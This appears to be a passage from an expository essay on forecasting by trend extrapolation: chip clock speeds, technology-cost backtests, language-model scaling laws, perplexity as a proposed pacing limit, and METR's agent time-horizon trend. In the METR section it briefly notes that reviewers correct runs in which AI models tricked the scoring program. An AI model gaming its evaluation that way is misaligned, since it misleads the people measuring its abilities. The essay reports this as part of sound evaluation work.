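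If the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls by only a factor of 1.4 per generation, and the heat doubles (2 × 1.4 / 1.4 = 2). In practice, engineers still found some energy savings. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* puts the later improvement at about a factor of two per generation, which was enough to offset the doubling in the number of transistors but not to allow a faster clock as well.

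Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling allowed, by dividing the work into shorter steps. In the late 1980s one clock cycle took the time of 60 to 90 basic circuit operations, and by 2003–2004 only 12 to 25. The steps could not keep getting shorter, because each must do some work. Shortening them also increased power consumption, and by the early 2000s chips were approaching 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can handle.

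### Why the speed curve gave no warning

A chart of clock speeds showed none of this. Speeds kept rising exponentially while voltages neared their minimum and chips neared their maximum heat. A backtest would not have helped either, because Intel's 1989 forecast had been too low, which seemed to justify a higher one.

The longer record contained one stall. Gelsinger noted that clock speeds had levelled off in the mid-1980s and picked up again after the industry switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses far less power. A forecaster who knew only the speeds could have learned that a pause was possible, but not when the next would come. The earlier recovery might even have suggested that the next pause would be short, but in the 2000s chip makers had no comparable replacement for CMOS.

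In the same paper where he predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz, Gelsinger extended the existing trends to 2008 and found that processors would need far too much power to be practical. He concluded that "business as usual" could not continue and suggested putting several processors on one chip, which the industry did. Because he understood the cause, he knew that something had to change, but he still overestimated the clock speed of 2010 by a factor of at least four.

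Some charts made the trend look more secure than it was. The chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* plots historical data for 1976 to 1999 and figures from a 2002 industry forecast for 2001 to 2016.

Whether progress in computing slowed depends on the measure. Single-processor performance improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and much more slowly after that. Chips with several processors kept getting faster at work that programmers could divide among the processors. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) examined more than 4,000 processors and graphics chips and found that smaller transistors remained essential to progress, but that chip design was becoming more important. A long exponential trend often consists of several technologies, each growing quickly and then levelling off as another takes over. Someone who forecasts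 only one of these technologies may miss when it levels off, even if the broader trend continues.

### Trends that survived

The backtests track almost entirely costs, so they would not have counted the clock-speed stall as a failure. They also cover a favourable selection of technologies. Nagy and colleagues included only products with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which products that failed early are unlikely to have. Production rarely fell much in their sample. Lafond and colleagues, who took most of their data from published studies of falling costs, acknowledge that their technologies are not a representative sample.

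Farmer and Lafond made part of the selection themselves, removing 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, because they showed no statistically significant improvement. Their test used each technology's whole record, including the years they later tried to forecast, so a forecaster at the time could not have made the same selection. They found similar results when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but this cannot correct for a bias that all the remaining ones share.

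Many of the records also end early. Much of the data on chemicals comes from a book published in 1972, just before the 1973 oil crisis made many of them more expensive to produce. Forecasts for those chemicals were therefore never tested against one of the largest shocks to their industry.

Nuclear and solar power show how much this selection can hide. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013, solar panels had become about 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity in the United States had become two or three times more expensive. A forecaster in the late 1950s could not have estimated either trend from past costs.

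## Scaling laws for training language models

To predict how well a large language model will perform, AI developers train a series of small ones, measure each, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. The fitted formula is called a scaling law. Developers rely on scaling laws because they can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once. Unlike forecasters of solar panel prices, who have to wait a year for each new data point, developers can produce their own data.

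### From small models to a formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that comes next in the training text gets a higher probability.

The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If *p* were always 1/7, the loss would be ln 7, or about 1.95. Researchers also report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or 7 in this example.

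In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell very regularly as parameters and training compute increased. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, provided the model had enough text and training. Ten times as much compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. A model's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth changed by a factor of 40.

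The loss can't keep falling by a fixed percentage forever, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

- *L* is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
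- *E* is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have.
- *A* / *N*^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- *B* / *D*^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. A program then searched for the constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses. It found *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives

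1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Each further improvement of the same size takes a larger increase in parameters or text. Halving the second term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much text.

### Two rules for spending a compute budget

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues favoured large models, recommending that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion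 tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. In one of their three methods, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text so that total compute stayed the same. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text, so the lowest loss was in between. They plotted the best model size against the compute budget and extended the line to Gopher's budget, about 190 times larger than the largest of the nine.

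Their three methods put the best size for that budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, far below Gopher's 280 billion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula shows why they expected it to do better:

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
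| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection. This is good evidence for the new rule because the forecast could easily have failed. But Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs of that size.

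Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had erred by using the same schedule for every run's learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this by imitating the 2020 experiments and changing one thing at a time. They measured the exponent *a* in the rule that the best model size grows in proportion to (compute)^*a*. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.88, which they adjusted to 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues had found about 0.5.

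| Set-up, with changes added in order | Exponent *a* |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

Lowering the learning rate over each run made little difference, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 without it. The other three changes accounted for most of the gap, and all of them mattered most for small models:

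- **The last layer.** Leaving out its compute made small models look much cheaper to train than they were.
- **The warmup.** Training starts with a low learning rate that gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warmup for every model, so small models needed extra text just to get through it.
- **The optimizer.** They also processed the same amount of text between adjustments for every model. The best small models therefore received only a few hundred adjustments.

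*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a related difference in how the two studies counted parameters. The 2020 study left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them.

In the imitation of the 2020 experiments, the mistaken rule accounted for 99.9% of the variation, slightly more than the corrected rule did. Small models were at a disadvantage that shrank steadily with size, which changed the slope of the fitted line without scattering the points around it. The close fit therefore did not reveal that the rule would fail for larger models.

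Many developers now depart from the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model trained on far more text costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget.

### A correction to the constants

The constants in the Hoffmann formula were slightly wrong too. Without access to the original data, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points badly.

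They found two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the data term about 13% too large for a typical amount of text. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, which made their results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow error ranges would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Their own fit was

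*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658.

For Chinchilla, the corrected constants give a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94. The gap widens with scale. For a model with 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens, which would take about 20,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the published constants give 1.75 and the corrected ones 1.84. By the corrected formula, no model of any size could reach 1.75, because the loss cannot fall below 1.82.

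The published constants also implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the other two methods and the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The advice to use more text still held because it did not depend only on the faulty fit.

### How far the curves extend

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained by the same method, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its researchers fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant, to the smaller models' losses. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss came out very close to it. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data.

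OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss before the training run finished, extrapolating across four orders of magnitude of compute, whereas many scaling laws are only fits to finished runs. But outsiders learned of the forecast after it had succeeded, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so nobody else could repeat the calculation.

The Hoffmann formula did less well in a backtest. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that the formula matched the recovered data well when fitted to runs from all the compute budgets. When they fitted it only to runs with small budgets and predicted runs across a 50-fold gap in compute, the predictions were noticeably worse, and they worsened further as the gap grew. OpenAI's task was easier in one respect, because it had to predict the loss of only one planned model, while the Hoffmann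 formula has to cover many combinations of model size and amount of training text.

Kaplan and colleagues had worked out in 2020 that their own curves could not all continue. Their rule increased the amount of training text only slowly as compute grew, so the loss they predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss they thought that much text could support. They placed this point at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The compute at that point was only about one and a half times what DeepMind later used for Chinchilla. The trend in loss with text thus showed that the trend in loss with compute would have to bend, whereas the clock-speed trend had contained no such sign.

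The supply of text is another limit. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion. They fitted their formula to runs that used less than one full pass through the data, so it does not cover training after a developer runs out of fresh text and has to repeat it.

### Theories of why the curves hold

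Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the gas laws, which relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. They hoped someone would find an underlying theory, like the molecular theory of gases, that could explain the scaling laws and show where they stop working.

One family of theories replaces the language model with a much simpler statistical model that researchers can analyse exactly. The central idea is that text contains a very long list of patterns, each less useful than the last. Suppose that learning the *n*th pattern removes *P* / *n*^*p* from the loss, with *p* greater than 1, and that a model of size *N* can learn only the first *N* patterns. The patterns it cannot learn then add

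*P* / (*N* + 1)^*p* + *P* / (*N* + 2)^*p* + … ≈ *P* / ((*p* − 1) *N*^(*p* − 1)).

This has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' size term, with α = *p* − 1. Their α of 0.34 would mean that the usefulness of the patterns falls off as 1 / *n*^1.34. Similar reasoning gives the data term, because a model takes longer to learn the weaker patterns.

Li and Maddison built a forecasting formula on these ideas. They added a term for the random noise from training on a small batch of text at a time, and an adjustment for a standard part of language models that affects how fast they learn. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, their formula predicted losses more accurately than the Hoffmann formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

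This is some evidence that the theory describes a real mechanism. But the theory is much weaker than the one behind eclipse predictions, because Li and Maddison had to estimate their formula's constants from training runs. It also does not use the properties of language to explain why usefulness should fall off at that particular rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes.

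### Loss and abilities

Developers can't tell from a model's predicted loss what the model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies produce it.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and scored higher on most tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. This was a larger gain than forecasters had expected in 2021, when they predicted that the best score would reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after DeepMind published Chinchilla's result. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

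In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Models up to a certain size scored close to zero or no better than chance, and larger ones scored much higher. If this is common, tests on small models can't show what a large one will do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability *q*, and only a perfect answer counts. The score is then *q*¹⁰. As *q* rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. The scores seem to show a new ability, even though a forecaster could have extended the steady trend in *q*.

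Schaeffer and colleagues later showed that scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong option 20%, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give them 40% and 45%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it chooses the wrong one. To forecast the score, a researcher must also predict the probability the model will give each wrong option.

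*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that carefully chosen scoring measures can reduce the irregularity but not remove it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task scores change with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Some of the others may follow a different predictable curve, so 39% is not the share of tasks that researchers can forecast. More seriously, they also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend, so a law found in one laboratory may not hold in another.

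OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 also had mixed results. The company successfully predicted the model's pass rate on a selection of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But on a test where models judged whether a bet had been a good decision regardless of its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data to the same loss had similar abilities, even if they differed in size or design. A forecaster could therefore use earlier models' scores to estimate the next model's abilities. This works as long as the developer uses the same kind of data and does little to the model after pretraining, but by 2026 leading developers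 were doing a great deal at that stage.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using the loss curve for safety as well as planning. He argued that perplexity should become a shared measure of progress, and he published OpenAI's own figures. Under his proposal, AI companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

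overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because OpenAI measures them on computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but the scaling law itself provides no such forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

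Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models improved greatly. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Extending OpenAI's loss curve through those years would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped, and would also have missed the sharp fall in loss in 2026.

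The flat stretch does not contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, model size and the amount of training text, not to dates. But it shows how much progress can come from other sources. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so the loss does not reflect any ability gained during it.

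Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic, made this his first objection to loss as a basis for limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published comparisons between loss and Anthropic's own index of capabilities, some of which appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

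| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI used extra reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason through problems before answering. They scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, which did not have this training, had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Loss still seems to matter, but a forecast from loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

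Researchers have begun to fit separate scaling laws for reinforcement learning. They usually measure the share of problems solved instead of loss, and since that share cannot exceed 100%, the curves have to flatten. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 processor-hours to compare training methods and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. They successfully forecast the performance of a 100,000 processor-hour run from smaller amounts of compute. Different methods levelled off at different success rates, so a curve fitted to one method does not give the limit for another.

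Kaplan also objected that developers could change their measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as calling this potentially "a more dangerous path". Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic, and outsiders can compare only how fast each company's loss is falling.

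The effect of such a limit depends on how much models can improve without a lower loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimated this from reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all the downloadable reasoning models (95% range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubted that the figure would apply to those models, especially if a limit left companies with no other way to improve them.

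## The time horizon trend for AI agents

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, so forecasters often track AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line) by their time horizon instead. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced this measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than the person.

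### How METR measures a horizon

METR's researchers start with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has full written instructions and a program that scores the result. The researchers then pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

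Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six times, with the same instructions. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and correct the scores. The researchers fit a curve to each model's results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the time in minutes that a task takes a human, and *p* is the model's probability of success. The constant α reflects the model's general strength, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls with each doubling of task length. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

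With made-up values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The model would succeed 86% of the time on 16-minute tasks, an eighth as long, and 14% of the time on tasks of about 17 hours, eight times as long.

An even chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some of them than on others. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

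Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. They estimate the horizons without using release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth is a finding and is not built into the method. There was also some reason to expect task length to matter. In its summary of the study (2025), METR suggests that agents have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than carrying out single steps.

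### A line that became steeper

The 2025 study found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the doubling time.

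| Models used | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 row barely tests the new suite on early models, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks made progress look faster, although the AI models had not changed. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering early estimates and raising later ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. Unlike the saros, which depends only on the Sun and Moon, a trend in time horizon therefore depends partly on the tasks used to measure it.

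The table also shows a change of pace on both suites. The later the starting year, the shorter the doubling time.

METR updated the measure again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much shorter horizons in company data on real work.

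### Extrapolating from five hours

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes (a little over five hours) on the January suite. The table below starts from five hours and projects one year ahead at each published rate.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3-fold | 16 hours |
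| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 35 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 17-fold | 86 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10-fold | 50 hours |

A forecaster in January 2026 could have chosen any of the first three rates, and their forecasts differ by a factor of five. The rate measured since 2023 gave the forecast closest to the actual figure, which was about a 40-hour week. The 3.6-month rate also fits well, but METR included the 2026 models when estimating it, so a forecaster could not have used it in January.

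This is a weak test of the rates because the starting point was uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range alone gives forecasts from 29 to 122 hours. The task suite also changed between the two measurements.

In early 2025, the best model on METR's chart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Reaching 40 hours, a working week, required 5.3 doublings, which at seven months each would have taken until early 2028. METR said at the time that if the trend held for another two to four years, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. On METR's own software tasks, agents reached that level in under two years. Growth stayed exponential, as the 2025 trend implied, but it was faster than forecast, so the forecast date was more than a year too late.

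### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a prediction on 14 January 2026 and revisited it seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

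In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. The best measured horizon had more than doubled in two and a half months. Ten months of the year remained, and one more doubling would reach Cotra's median forecast.

The new measurement was very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end equals the estimate for Opus 4.5, which would mean no progress, and the upper end is about 12 times that estimate. The suite had few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 could do most of them, so the results did little to distinguish a 10-hour horizon from a 50-hour one.

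Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

By November, leading models had time horizons of about 40 hours, near the top of Cotra's January range and well below the revised guess. The November figure comes from different tasks, and the year had some weeks left, so it doesn't settle either forecast. But the revision shows how much one noisy point at the end of a short record can change an extrapolation. If the time horizon had kept doubling every 89 days, it would have grown from 12 hours to almost 130 in ten months.

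Forecasters also underestimated progress on a related measure, the horizon of models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forecast from data up to April 2026 predicted, at the median, that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, probably reached 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough too, because the model solved nearly all of the test problems.

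### Reasoning models and the change of pace

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for the same steepening in other data, because a change in METR's chart alone might be explained by the choice of tasks. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures: METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index from the machine-learning test WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

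Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. This solves a practical problem, since an easy benchmark stops being informative once every new model gets full marks, while a hard one gives no information about older models. The statistical technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

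1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI scaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to make them comparable with the Capabilities Index. Such a scale can show whether progress has sped up, but a score of 150 has no meaning by itself, whereas a time horizon comes in hours.

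Epoch AI backtested eight kinds of curve, repeating the test each time with one more observation in the early part of the record. On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for the rest. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

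The exception was WeirdML, where a single line did best. That test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not recently trained models for that setting. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

This links the faster pace to reasoning models but doesn't identify the cause. Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power while answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the start of the faster pace in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have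 sped up as much.

### Whether the record gave any warning

Before 2024, the scores showed no sign of the change. They came from a handful of models from 2019 to 2023, none of them reasoning models. Epoch AI could compare two trend lines in 2026 because its researchers knew by then which models belonged on each.

After the change began, the signs of it were hard to interpret. In its 2025 study, METR noted that the time horizon of models from 2024 onwards might be doubling every three to five months, but it kept seven months as its main figure because the faster estimate rested on only six data points. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. He judged progress to be somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

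Greenblatt had earlier expected faster growth, with the horizon possibly reaching eight hours by August 2025, because developers were about to use far more reinforcement learning, especially on programming tasks with answers that a program can check. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two to four hours, and the first estimate above eight hours came with Opus 4.6 the following February. Because he knew how developers were training their models, Greenblatt could foresee an acceleration before it showed in the scores, but he got the date wrong. Gelsinger's knowledge of the heat problem in computer chips had a similar limitation.

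Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's results from the January suite. The curves matched those results equally well but gave very different forecasts, so more data from the same period would not necessarily have helped to choose between them.

Suppose one forecaster expects every doubling to take 3.6 months, and another expects the first to take 3.6 months and each later one to take 10% less time than the one before. After three doublings, the two forecasts differ by only about one month, far too little to detect with intervals as wide as METR's. But in the second forecast, infinitely many doublings take a total of 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within three years. A curve of this kind must fail at some point, but no one can tell from the early data when it will.

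### Compute and the expected slowdown

Some forecasters have tried to tie the time horizon to its inputs. The simplest version assumes that

horizon = constant × (training compute)^*k*.

Parker Whitfill and colleagues found that compute and time horizons had both historically grown three- to fourfold a year, so the horizon grew roughly in proportion to compute. If that relationship holds, slower growth in compute would slow the horizon's growth too. For example, if compute growth fell from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to 14.

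As with Wright's law, this is weak evidence that one drives the other, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will fit such a formula. The match then ended when growth accelerated. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, so if compute was still growing 3.3-fold a year, *k* would have to be nearly 2.

Reinforcement learning could explain the mismatch, and it also gives a reason to expect the mismatch to end. Developers at first spent only a small part of their compute on it, so they could multiply that part without raising the total much. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, increasing it 50-fold raises the total by only about half. A further tenfold increase would quadruple the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

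On this reasoning, one forecast from early 2026 was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a seven-month doubling time. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. The forecast also included the possibility that AI would become useful enough in AI research to speed up progress further.

The 3.6-month doubling time in the November update shows no sign of the predicted slowdown. The slowdown may have already started, because a rate fitted to several years of models responds slowly to a recent change. It could also still come, because the forecast period includes 2027.

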